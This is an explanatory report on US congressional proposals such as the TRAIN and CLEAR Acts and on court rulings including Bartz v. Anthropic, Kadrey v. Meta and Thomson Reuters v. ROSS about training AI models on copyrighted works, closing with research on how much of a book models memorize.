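# The TRAIN Act and other proposals in Congress on AI training with copyrighted works

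## What Congress is being asked to decide

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images, music or video on request. A developer (whoever builds, owns or substantially modifies such a model and handles its data) trains it by running it over very large collections of existing works and adjusting its internal numbers, which involves copying the works. Many of these works are under copyright, and developers have often copied them without asking the owners. US law does not yet settle whether they may. *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) cites a survey that counts over 150 lawsuits against AI companies, and the judges who have ruled so far disagree on important points. Congress could write its own rule, and members have proposed several, but none has been enacted.

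In *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*, published by Newsweek on November 26, 2026, Giella (2026) reported that the 120th Congress, which begins in January 2027, might be the first to take up comprehensive AI copyright law. Giella gave fairly general reasons, citing a bipartisan mood on AI regulation and growing concern about how quickly the technology changes, and named no hearing, vote or markup (where a committee amends a bill and decides whether to advance it). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) were just as tentative about AI policy in general in their *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. They thought that the voters who had given Democrats both chambers had also given lawmakers a mandate on AI, but they called the shape of the effort "as yet unclear." The House and Senate fill their committees only after a new Congress convenes, so the lack of dates is weak evidence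 about anyone's intentions.

In July 2025 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on AI training, at which, as Giella recounts, the attorney Maxwell Pritt accused Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic of the largest domestic piracy of intellectual property in the nation's history. More recent activity in Congress has leaned toward other issues. On June 30, 2026, the House subcommittee responsible for copyright held a hearing that House Judiciary Committee Republicans (2026) announced as *A Midlife Crisis? IP and the Internet After 40*. In *House Committee Weighs Copyright, AI and Anti-Piracy Web Reforms*, Legis1 (2026) highlighted two concerns from the hearing, online piracy and unauthorized digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a real person's voice or likeness. The NO FAKES Act, which covers replicas but not training, has advanced further than any bill on training. The Senate Judiciary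 Committee approved it unanimously, as Siler (2026) reported in *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*.

The argument is sharper outside the committees. In September 2026 the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI in a copyright case. Twelve House Democrats then accused the department of doing so without first consulting the Copyright Office or the Patent and Trademark Office, according to a November news item excerpted by Copyhype (2026), a blog on copyright law. Digital Content Next, a trade body for publishers, sees new opportunities on copyright in a Democratic Congress, judging by a November 12 headline in Newsroom America. *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone* (McSherry and Noble, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues against changing the law.

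### Where the copying happens

It helps to follow one book. Suppose a novel came out last year and is on sale as a paperback and an e-book.

To train a model on a book, a developer first has to get a copy. It can buy the paperback and scan the pages, license a file from the publisher, or download one from a shadow library, a website that distributes copies of books or papers without permission. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both bought print books and downloaded pirated ones. Each of these methods gives the developer a new digital copy.

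The developer then stores the file, alongside perhaps millions of others, and may copy it again for backup or to move it between machines. Some stored books are never used for training. Anthropic kept its pirated books in what the court called a "central library" and trained on only parts of it.

If the novel is a candidate for training, software next extracts the plain text, strips out page numbers and running headers, looks for duplicates, and discards material that seems unlikely to help. This creates a second, cleaned version of the novel. Another program splits the text into tokens, which are short runs of characters, and replaces each token with a number. Anyone with the table that matches numbers to tokens can turn the numbers back into the text.

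Training in the narrow sense begins only at this point. The system loads a stretch of the tokenized text into memory, and the model calculates how probable each possible next token is. The training program compares that calculation with the token that follows in the novel and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token more probable next time. It repeats this across the whole collection. At the end, the developer has a finished model and usually still has the stored files, which it can reuse for the next model.

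It is disputed whether the finished model also contains a copy of the novel. Judge William Alsup described much the same steps in his June 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by book authors, and assumed for that ruling that the model retained compressed copies. Copying took place either way, because the developer made several complete copies before the model existed.

These distinctions matter in drafting a bill because a rule about training alone might not cover a pirated book that a developer stored and never used, and a rule about piracy would not cover a book that the developer bought and scanned. Every step also happens on machines that belong to the developer or its suppliers, which the novelist cannot inspect. The TRAIN Act, a Senate bill on access to training records, responds to this problem. In *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN)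 Act of 2025* (2025), a summary published by Senator Peter Welch, the bill's sponsors argue that owners have no reliable way to confirm whether a company used their works, and that current law does not require the company to tell them.

### The copyright law behind the dispute

The Copyright Act of 1976 gives the owner of a work the exclusive right "to reproduce the copyrighted work in copies." It defines copies to include any material object that holds the work "by any method now known or later developed." Copyhype argues that Congress chose this broad wording so that the right would extend to technologies not yet imagined. A file on a server easily fits the definition. It is more debatable whether the fragments that pass through a processor's memory during training count as copies, because the Act also requires that a copy last for more than a transitory time. But a rights holder (the person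 or company that owns the copyright or an exclusive right under it) seldom has to rely on those fragments when a complete novel is in storage.

An author owns the copyright from the moment of writing, without any paperwork. But as the Congressional Research Service notes, an owner must register the work with the Copyright Office before suing for infringement, though the Copyright Act exempts most foreign works. Training collections hold enormous numbers of photographs, blog posts and songs that nobody ever registered, and the owners of those works must register them before they can sue. Registration may also become more expensive. The Copyright Office has proposed fee increases that the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, called dramatic in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from March 2026*.

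Registration also affects how much money is at stake. An owner who wins can always claim actual losses and the infringer's profits, but it is hard to prove what one novel among millions contributed to a model. The Act also offers statutory damages, which need no proof of loss. These range from $750 to $30,000 per work, but a court can award up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, or as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to know that it was infringing. Each work brings one award, however many times the developer copied it. For 100,000 books, the ordinary minimum would total $75 million and the maximum for willful infringement $15 billion.

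Statutory damages are generally available only if the owner registered the work before the infringement began, or within three months of first publication. An author who learns years later that a model's training data included her book, and registers the book only then, can still sue over that copying but cannot claim statutory damages for it.

All of this assumes that the copying was unlawful. Developers answer that it was fair use, the defense that makes some unlicensed copying lawful. Congress wrote four factors into the Act for judging it:

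1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Developers argue that training is a transformative use, one with a new purpose or character, while rights holders point to the commercial product that comes out at the end.
2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Copyright protects creative expression more strongly than facts, so this factor tends to count against a developer that trains on novels or songs.
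3. The amount of the work used. Training normally takes in the whole of a work, and the developer has to show that it reasonably needed all of it.
4. The effect on the potential market for the work or on its value. Much of the current dispute is about market dilution, the theory that a flood of AI-made works can harm the market for the originals even when none of the new works copies an old one.

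The Supreme Court has described the last factor as the most important and the doctrine as a whole as "flexible." Courts weigh the factors together on the facts of each case, so a win for one developer does not guarantee a win for the next. A May 2025 Copyright Office report similarly concluded that some uses of copyrighted works for training will qualify as fair use and some will not. That reading of the law may well be right, but it makes it hard for a novelist or a developer to plan.

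### What Congress can do about it

Congress wrote the fair use provision, so it can also add a specific rule that permits or restricts training. The Copyright Act already contains many exceptions, several of them tied to particular technologies, so an exception for training would not be unusual in form. None of the main proposals would create one, however. The Trump administration believes that training on copyrighted material is lawful, but it has not asked Congress to declare it so. Its legislative framework of March 2026 urges Congress to do nothing that would affect how the courts resolve the question.

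Congress could instead forbid training without permission by letting people sue over it. Two bills and one draft would do this for some or all copyrighted material. This approach raises practical questions as well as legal ones, and commentators disagree about whether a developer could find and pay the owners of all the material needed to train a large model.

Licensing rules are meant to ease that difficulty. Under a collective license, one organization negotiates for many owners and distributes the money, as in music. Under a compulsory license, the law grants permission at a set rate and the owner cannot refuse. An opt-out rule allows the use unless the owner objects in a prescribed way. The Copyright Office has reservations about compulsory licenses and opt-outs, and recommends letting the licensing market develop without government intervention for now.

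A more modest option is to require disclosure without changing the law of fair use. The TRAIN Act would let a rights holder subpoena a developer's training records. The *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act* (2026), or CLEAR Act, would require developers to give notice to the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. It would also let copyright owners sue a developer that fails to do so (IPWatchdog, 2026, *CLEAR Act Would Establish Notice Requirements for Copyrighted Works*). Neither bill would make training itself lawful or unlawful, so how useful the information is to a novelist depends a good deal on what the courts decide.

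Congress could also wait. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the Register made no definitive recommendation on training when she discussed it with senators in May 2026. She noted that the rulings were unpredictable and divergent, but also that new licensing markets might reduce the uncertainty. Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, was uneasy about waiting. He said the courts had ended up with a narrower standard for what can be patented than Congress first intended, and he feared a similar outcome for copyright. His worry is serious because developers and rights holders will build their businesses around whatever the courts decide, which would make a later correction harder to pass. But if Congress acts early, it has to guess at facts about markets and harm that the lawsuits are still bringing out.

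### The proposals, and why they must start again

The 119th Congress ends at noon on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses, and its supporters have to reintroduce it in the 120th, with a new number and committee referral. They can reuse the text, but cosponsors do not carry over.

The TRAIN Act has lapsed once before. Welch, a Vermont Democrat, introduced it on November 21, 2024 (Copyright Alliance, *November 2024 Roundup of Copyright News*), with only weeks left in the 118th Congress. He was the only sponsor named on that first text, the *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2024). When he reintroduced the bill in July 2025, three senators joined him, two of them Republicans, and a House version followed in January 2026. A lapse need not hurt a bill that is still gaining support, although it does cause delay.

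The bills below have no recorded official action beyond introduction and referral to a committee. The TRAIN Act's status comes from a January 2026 file on GovInfo (2025), the federal government's publishing site. *TRAIN Act*, an entry by the private tracker PRIA, adds a third House sponsor in March 2026 and lists no roll call votes. *2025 Developments* (2025), in the Copyright Society's journal, reports the COPIED Media Act's referral. The Congressional Research Service's update of November 17, 2026 still described what all of these measures "would" do.

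| Proposal | Number | Sponsors | What it would do | Last official action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAIN Act | S. 2455 | Welch (D-VT), Blackburn (R-TN), Hawley (R-MO), Schiff (D-CA) | Let rights holders subpoena records of the works used in training | Referred to Senate Judiciary Committee, July 24, 2025 |
| TRAIN Act (identical House bill) | H.R. 7209 | Dean (D-PA), Moran (R-TX), Lee (R-FL) | Same | Referred to House Judiciary Committee, January 22, 2026 |
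| CLEAR Act | S. 3813 | Schiff (D-CA), Curtis (R-UT) | Require developers to notify the Copyright Office of copyrighted works used in training | Introduced February 10, 2026 |
| COPIED Media Act | S. 1396 | Cantwell (D-WA), Blackburn (R-TN), Heinrich (D-NM) | Create liability for training on some copyrighted material | Referred to Senate Commerce Committee, April 9, 2025 |
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | S. 2367 | Hawley (R-MO), Blumenthal (D-CT) | Create liability for training on copyrighted works or personal data without consent | Introduced July 21, 2025 |
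| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | None | Blackburn (R-TN) | Create liability for unlicensed training, within a broader AI bill | None (discussion draft) |
| National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence | None | White House | Leave fair use to the courts; have Congress consider voluntary collective licensing | None (recommendations of March 2026) |

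## What the courts have ruled so far

Very few of the more than 150 copyright lawsuits against AI companies have reached a ruling on fair use. The Congressional Research Service described three such rulings in November 2026. Two federal trial judges in San Francisco ruled two days apart in June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* in September 2026.

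All three courts ruled at summary judgment, when a judge can decide an issue without a trial because no important fact is in dispute. Each side must have its evidence ready by then, and in *Kadrey* the authors lost largely because they did not. *Bartz* and *Kadrey* come from trial courts, so no other judge has to follow them. Federal trial judges in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands must follow the Third Circuit, but those in California and New York, where the largest suits against developers are, do not have to.

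The table shows which side each factor favored. The *ROSS* column gives the trial judge's February 2025 findings, which Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training* (2025) summarizes. The Third Circuit later upheld his result.

| | *Bartz* | *Kadrey* | *ROSS* (trial court) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | Anthropic | Meta | Thomson Reuters |
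| Nature of the work | Authors | Authors | ROSS |
| Amount used | Anthropic | Meta | ROSS |
| Effect on the market | Anthropic | Meta, for lack of evidence of harm | Thomson Reuters |
| Was training fair use? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Was downloading pirated books fair use? | No, where the company kept them in a general library | Yes, because the purpose was training | Not at issue |

### *Bartz v. Anthropic*

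The novelist Andrea Bartz and two nonfiction writers, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in 2024. Judge William Alsup separately considered the company's copying of books for training, its scanning of purchased books, and its library of pirated files.

Anthropic won on training. Alsup called generative AI "quintessentially transformative," because a model takes in books to produce different text. He accepted that the company reasonably needed to copy whole books. The nature of the works counted against Anthropic, which had wanted the books for their expressive qualities, but this did not change the result. On market effects, he reasoned that Claude did not give readers infringing copies that would displace demand for the originals. The authors had not claimed that Claude produced such copies, so the ruling leaves open what should happen when a model reproduces passages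 from its training data.

Scanning was fair use too. Anthropic had paid for the paper books and was converting them into digital files for its own use.

Alsup treated the pirated library differently. Anthropic had kept those books for any number of future uses and had trained on only some of them, so it could not justify the whole collection by pointing to training. He also doubted that downloading a book from a pirate site could ever be fair use when the developer could have bought it. That remark was dicta, meaning it was not necessary to decide the case and so carries less weight.

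### The $1.5 billion settlement

Anthropic had therefore won on the issue that matters most to developers but still faced a trial over damages. Alsup had found that it downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. Many were duplicates or books not registered in time to claim statutory damages, and the eventual settlement listed only 482,460 works. Even for that number, the maximum award of $150,000 per work would have come to about $72 billion.

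The parties settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case from Alsup, gave final approval on July 20, 2026. The settlement is about $3,000 per work, four times the ordinary statutory minimum and one-fiftieth of the maximum. Some class members objected that this was too little. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), the judge answered that a verdict of many billions would carry its own risk, because courts have set constitutional limits on very large totals of statutory damages.

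Owners filed claims for 440,490 of the works, or 91.3 percent. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) puts typical participation in class actions below 10 percent. Unclaimed shares stay in the fund. The judge cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.6 million, roughly half what they requested. Dividing the fund after those fees by the number of works with claims gives around $3,175 per work, before administrative costs. Authors will usually share that with their publishers. Anthropic is paying in four installments, the last due in September 2027, as Silicon Canals reported.

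The $3,000 payment per book may be weak evidence of what a training license would cost. The owners gave up only their claims over Anthropic's past acquisition and copying of the listed works, up to August 25, 2025. They can still sue over Claude's output and over future conduct. Anthropic must destroy the files it took from two shadow libraries. According to the Authors Guild, Anthropic has also represented that no part of either collection went into any model it released commercially. If so, the money pays mainly for acquiring and keeping the books. News reports encouraged readers to see it as the price of training, including the Associated Press story that ran as Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026), whose headline described the books as "used to train Claude."

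The settlement also ended the suit before an appeals court could review either half of Alsup's ruling. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* reported that the case did not set the precedent other companies had been dreading.

### *Kadrey v. Meta* and the split over downloading

Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a suit by thirteen authors whose books the company had downloaded from shadow libraries to train its Llama models. He agreed with Alsup about the first three factors. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he held that because the use was highly transformative, the authors could prevail only if they decisively won on market harm, but they had very little evidence of it.

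The authors claimed two kinds of harm. They argued that Llama could reproduce parts of their books, but Meta's expert could not get it to produce more than about fifty words of any book, even with prompts designed to extract the text. They also argued that Meta had deprived them of license fees for training. Chhabria rejected this as circular. Any unlicensed use deprives the owner of a fee, so counting that fee as harm assumes that the owner had a right to it, which is the point in dispute.

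He thought a third argument, market dilution, might well have won, but the authors had hardly developed it. He therefore limited his decision, writing that it showed only that these plaintiffs had made the wrong arguments and had failed to build a record for the right one, not that Meta's training was lawful. Because the case was not a class action, the ruling on training bound only Meta and the thirteen authors.

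The two judges disagreed about downloading pirated books. Alsup treated it as a separate use that needed its own justification. Chhabria saw it as the first step in training, and held that because Meta's ultimate use was transformative, the downloading was too. The facts explain some of this difference, since Anthropic was building a permanent general library and Meta's purpose, as Chhabria saw it, was to train Llama. But Alsup's doubts about pirate sites would apply to Meta as well.

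Take the novel from the previous section, and suppose that a developer downloads it from a shadow library, trains on it and then deletes the file. Chhabria's reasoning would excuse the download. Alsup's probably would not. If the developer downloads the novel and never trains on it, even Chhabria's reasoning offers little help, because no transformative use follows. The distinction is worth a great deal of money: Anthropic is paying $1.5 billion over its pirated books, while Meta owed these authors nothing for downloading theirs. (Chhabria did leave open a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books, because file-sharing software can upload pieces of a file to other users while it downloads the rest.)

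### *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*

The Third Circuit's decision is the first from a US appeals court on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in a judicial opinion. ROSS, a now-defunct startup, wanted to build a search engine that would take a legal question in plain language and return relevant passages from opinions. The opinions themselves are free for anyone to copy.

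ROSS hired a contractor to write about 25,000 memos, which it used to train its system to recognize relevant passages. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, labeled from "great" to "irrelevant." The drafters based many of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, and the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared a batch of headnotes with the memo questions and the opinions, and concluded that no reasonable juror could deny the copying of 2,243 headnotes.

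Judge Bibas planned in 2023 to let a jury decide on fair use, but he changed his mind in February 2025 and ruled for Thomson Reuters. On appeal, Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026) that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case." The headnotes were creative enough for copyright protection, and ROSS had used them for a highly similar purpose, as an aspiring direct competitor. The evidence of competition was unusually plain. ROSS advertised its product against Westlaw at comparable prices, its executives hoped it would substitute for Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

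In an earlier decision, in April 2026, the Third Circuit found that UpCodes, a searchable database of building codes, was probably making fair use when it republished technical standards word for word. ROSS relied heavily on this decision. But the law firm Sterne Kessler pointed out after the oral argument that the owner of the standards had failed to prove that UpCodes took business from it, whereas Thomson Reuters seemed better placed to show concrete harm. As in *Kadrey*, proof of lost business seems to have mattered more than the amount of copying.

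Montgomery-Reeves noted that ROSS's system "was not a generative AI, meaning it would not create any new expression." This limits how far the decision applies to generative models. Their developers can argue that training serves a new purpose because the models write new text, an argument ROSS did not have. A chatbot also does not compete with a novel the way two legal research services compete with each other. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, added that the headnotes were relatively uncreative. This difference helps the copyright owners in the generative cases, many of which concern more creative works such as novels and songs.

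Lawyers nevertheless expect litigants to test the court's reasoning in those cases almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, Madigan (2026) argues that the ruling should worry generative AI defendants (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). He has a point, because ROSS copied the headnotes only to train its program and showed users public text, never the headnotes themselves. Many developers argue in their defense that their models do not reproduce the works they learned from, but ROSS lost even though this was true of its program.

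Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticizes the decision on another ground, arguing that the court misapplied merger, the doctrine that denies protection to expression when there are very few ways to express an idea. The argument has some merit, because Westlaw's guidelines generally called for editors to follow the court's language, and there may be only so many accurate ways to state a rule of law in a few lines. If it is right, ROSS should have won before any court considered fair use, and the case would offer little guidance on training.

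Bibas's trial ruling also opened a disagreement about license fees. He counted both the market for legal research and a potential market for "data to train legal AIs" (quoted in Sookman 2025). ROSS had to show that this potential market did not exist or would not suffer, and Thomson Reuters did not have to show that it sold such data. JD Supra's *What Thomson Reuters v. Ross Does and Doesn’t Say About Fair Use* predicted that courts in the generative AI cases would study this part of his opinion. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees. If other judges side with Bibas, a copyright owner could show harm without evidence that AI-made works had cost her a sale.

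### Whether market dilution should count

Judges disagree about whether the fourth fair use factor covers sales that an author loses to AI-generated books that don't copy the author's own. Suppose a developer trains a model on a new thriller, and people use the model to publish ten thousand other thrillers. None of them copies a sentence or a character, but some readers buy them instead of the original.

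Alsup rejected the authors' complaint about competing works, comparing it to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce an explosion of them. In his view, copyright exists to encourage new writing, not to shield authors from the competition that follows. Chhabria found the comparison inapt because no schoolchild can turn out countless books in a fraction of the usual time. He expected the damage to vary by author. He suggested that a flood of AI-written mysteries would hardly affect Agatha Christie's sales but might keep the next Agatha Christie from finding readers.

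The Copyright Office had taken the same position as Chhabria in May 2025, a month before he ruled. It conceded that the theory was "uncharted territory" but relied on the wording of the fourth factor, which Congress did not limit to the effect of infringing copies. The Office also said that AI systems produce material so quickly and on such a scale that the human authors whose books were used to train them could lose sales.

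Critics reply that copyright gives an author rights in a particular work, not in its genre or style, so anyone may read a thriller and write a rival to it. If lawful rivals count against fair use, the author gains some control over books she has no rights in. JD Supra quotes a version of this view, that the fourth factor concerns "specific, granular substitution" of one work for another. The Supreme Court has also limited what the word "effect" covers. In a 1994 case, it held that a devastating parody may destroy demand for the original without causing any harm that copyright recognizes, because it does so through criticism and does not replace the original.

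The copyright scholar Matthew Sag objects to an earlier step in the argument. In a comment on the OpenAI litigation, he defends a principle of "non-expressive use," which he and others have advanced for more than a decade. Roughly, copyright protects the communication of an author's expression to readers, so copying a work only to extract information about it does not intrude on the author's rights. On that view, a model's later effect on the market matters only if the model passes on the original expression.

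The parody case supports the critics less than it might seem to, since AI-written thrillers do replace the original for some readers. *ROSS* also weakens the idea that only infringing copies can cause relevant harm, because the court counted ROSS's competition against it even though anyone could legally copy what ROSS gave its users. But ROSS set out to replace one identifiable product, while dilution spreads the harm across a whole genre, and it is much harder to tell which act of copying caused it.

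I think this causation problem is more serious than the dispute over the statute's wording, and the rulings have not resolved it. One thriller among millions of books adds almost nothing to a model's ability to write thrillers. The Supreme Court partly answers this by telling judges to consider what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread, which lets an author point to the copying of thrillers in general. But the developer can reply that it would have trained on licensed and out-of-copyright books instead, and that the resulting model would have flooded the same market. Whether that model would write thrillers nearly as well is a factual question, and a plaintiff who relies on dilution will probably need expert evidence on it as well as sales figures.

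### *In re OpenAI* and the other pending cases

The next ruling on dilution may come from *In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* in New York. It is a multidistrict proceeding, in which one judge handles the pretrial stages of similar federal suits together. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) counted twelve suits against OpenAI and Microsoft before Judge Sidney Stein in April 2025. The defendants have moved for summary judgment, which the plaintiffs, including news organizations and book authors, oppose.

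Stein sits in the Second Circuit, so he must follow two of its older decisions but none of the three rulings. In 2015 the Second Circuit held that Google made fair use of millions of library books when it scanned them to build a search tool that displayed short snippets. In 1994 it held that Texaco's photocopying of journal articles for its researchers was not fair use, in part because publishers had a workable way to sell licenses. OpenAI's lawyers rely on the Google decision, among others. The Copyright Alliance (2026), in a brief for the plaintiffs, argues that the Google case was different and that robust markets for training licenses now exist. The argument about licenses has a better chance before Stein than it had before Chhabria, because Stein must follow the Texaco decision.

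In the same brief, the Copyright Alliance argues that the Supreme Court undermined many of the defendants' precedents in 2023. That case concerned Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, and the Court held that a new meaning or style was not enough when the portrait served the same commercial purpose as the photograph it was based on. The Alliance also asks Stein to weigh the knowing use of pirated material heavily against fair use, a position closer to Alsup's than to Chhabria's.

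People and organizations that are not parties to the case have submitted arguments in 56 amicus briefs, a remarkable number for a trial court. In April 2025 ChatGPT Is Eating the World could find amicus briefs in only two AI copyright cases. Most of the 56 support the copyright owners, according to summaries that Copyhype collected. Unions of actors, screenwriters and musicians filed a joint brief. Literary translators argued that they are authors too, and compared a translation to a cover of a song. A group of AI startups told Stein that they build products on licensed content or help creators license their work, and that this is commercially viable. On the other side, the Justice Department asked him to treat training on copyrighted text, considered separately from the model's output, as a highly transformative fair use, according to a summary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

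The publishers' brief argues dilution directly, citing a Microsoft employee who concluded that the economic victims of language models included authors who could no longer sell their books because of AI-generated substitutes. The remark is awkward for the defense because Microsoft is a defendant, though one employee's conclusion does not measure lost sales. Its use in the brief suggests that the plaintiffs have learned from *Kadrey* and are gathering the evidence that Chhabria found missing.

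The motions were still pending in late November 2026. Stein faces no binding deadline, although federal judges must report motions left undecided for more than six months. A ruling for OpenAI would probably lead to an appeal to the Second Circuit, while a ruling against it could lead to trials before any appeal. Either way, the Second Circuit seems unlikely to give a final answer in 2027.

Another fair use decision could arrive sooner, in a suit that music publishers brought against Anthropic in October 2023. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the publishers asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule that the company infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and through Claude's output. Anthropic asked for the opposite ruling in April, arguing that training on the lyrics was fair use and that users,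 rather than the company, cause any lyrics to appear, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). The case therefore raises the question of what follows when a model's output contains protected text, which the *Bartz* plaintiffs left out.

Lee's comments have been mixed. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that at a hearing in October 2026 she seemed open to the view that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use. At a later hearing she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Judges often test both sides at a hearing, so neither remark is a strong sign of how she will rule. In November a California federal judge dismissed separate claims by music publishers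 over more than 20,000 songs but allowed them to amend the complaint, Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports.

*In re Mosaic LLM*, a suit in the same California district over MosaicML's models, has also reached summary judgment. In August 2026, publishers' groups sought permission to file a brief in that case through the Association of American Publishers' *Motion for Leave to File an Amici Curiae Brief* (2026). ROSS has until December 28, 2026, to ask the Supreme Court to review the Third Circuit's decision, unless it sought a rehearing first or obtains an extension. No appeals court has yet decided a fair use case about a generative model.

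### What the rulings leave for a statute to change

A law against unlicensed training would reverse the part of *Bartz* that Anthropic won, along with the result in *Kadrey*. Copyright owners can already sue over a pirated library, the issue Anthropic lost in *Bartz*, if they registered their works and can find out that the library exists. Disclosure would help them find out, but the TRAIN Act's subpoena covers records of works used in training, and much of Anthropic's payment in *Bartz* was for acquiring and storing books.

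*Kadrey* leaves two questions that Congress could settle in a few lines: whether the fourth factor includes competition from works that copy nothing, known as dilution, and whether a transformative purpose excuses the use of a pirated source. If Congress settles neither, owners will have to prove dilution one case at a time, which favors those who can afford economists. Even if Congress says that dilution counts, owners would still have to prove that it happened.

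Most of these changes would not affect the ruling in *ROSS*. Thomson Reuters won under existing law, and a statute about generative models would not cover ROSS's system, which was not generative. The TRAIN Act also covers only developers of generative models, so a database owner who suspected a company like ROSS of copying the database could not use the Act's subpoena and would have to sue first.

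## Evidence on whether training harms creators

The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* lost for lack of evidence of harm. Researchers have since produced much more evidence, but most of it measures the effects of generative AI in general, not of training on copyrighted works. "Harm" also means three different things in this debate. In the case of the novel from the first section, a chatbot might reproduce its text for someone who would otherwise have bought it, people might use the model to write other novels that take some of its readers, or the novelist might miss out on the fee the developer would have paid for permission to train.

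### The missing license fee

Although the lost fee is the easiest of these harms to describe, it is the hardest to count because, as Chhabria pointed out in *Kadrey*, the argument for it is circular. Suppose a license to train on the novel would have cost $500. If training is fair use, the novelist has lost nothing the law entitled her to, just as a reviewer who quotes a paragraph owes her no fee. If training is not fair use, the $500 is a real loss, but the court must have had a reason other than the lost fee for deciding so.

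The Second Circuit partly avoided this circularity in the Texaco photocopying case. It counted lost fees only in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed," and found that the market for photocopying licenses qualified. The Copyright Alliance cites actual deals to argue that AI training meets the same test, since developers already buy content from owners. OpenAI signed with the Associated Press and Axel Springer in 2023, Amazon with The New York Times in 2025, and the major record labels with the AI music company Klay later that year.

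In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, filed in support of neither side, Sag (2026) answers that copyright owners cannot control markets for transformative uses, and that licenses that grant access or avoid a lawsuit do not establish a broader market. He cites a 2006 Second Circuit decision about a book that reproduced Grateful Dead concert posters. The publisher had first tried to negotiate a license, but the court held that its willingness to pay did not stop it from relying on fair use.

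Sag's point about access is a good one, because many deals cover several things at once. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes the company's agreements with more than 20 publications as partnerships to reach new audiences. A developer may be paying for a feed of current articles, for the right to display them, or to avoid a lawsuit, and the announcement of a deal seldom shows how much of the price is for training. *ROSS* is a clearer example. According to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Thomson Reuters pointed out that ROSS had paid a third party for training data after failing to get a license. ROSS replied that it was the only company using headnotes for AI, which would make the market for them thin.

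Unlike a court, Congress can create the right that a licensing fee depends on. Existing deals are evidence that some owners and developers can agree on terms. But the fees that owners miss out on are not an independent reason to require permission, since nobody owes those fees until Congress or the courts decide that permission is necessary.

### How much of a book a model can reproduce

A model has memorized a passage if its internal numbers encode the wording closely enough to reproduce it. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured memorization of 200 books by 14 models that anyone can download. They drew half the books at random from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000, and picked the rest themselves, including very popular titles and books by the *Kadrey* plaintiffs. They counted a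 passage of about 37 words as memorized if the model, given the text just before it, would reproduce it exactly at least once in a thousand attempts. They then calculated the share of each book that falls within such passages.

Most of the models had memorized very little of most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized the most, but the amount varied enormously from book to book.

| Book | Model | Share memorized |
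|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | Llama 3.1 70B | About 96% |
| *The Alchemist* | Llama 3.1 70B | About 49% |
| *The Alchemist* | Qwen 2.5 72B | About 6% |
| *The Alchemist* | DeepSeek V1 67B | About 4% |
| *Beloved* | Llama 3.1 70B | About 12.5% |
| *Sandman Slim* | All models tested | Under 0.4% |

Reproducing a passage once in a thousand attempts is a low threshold. If a passage counts only when the model reproduces it at least half the time, the figure for *Harry Potter* falls to 43 percent, which is still a lot of text. The researchers also got the model to produce a nearly exact copy of the whole book.

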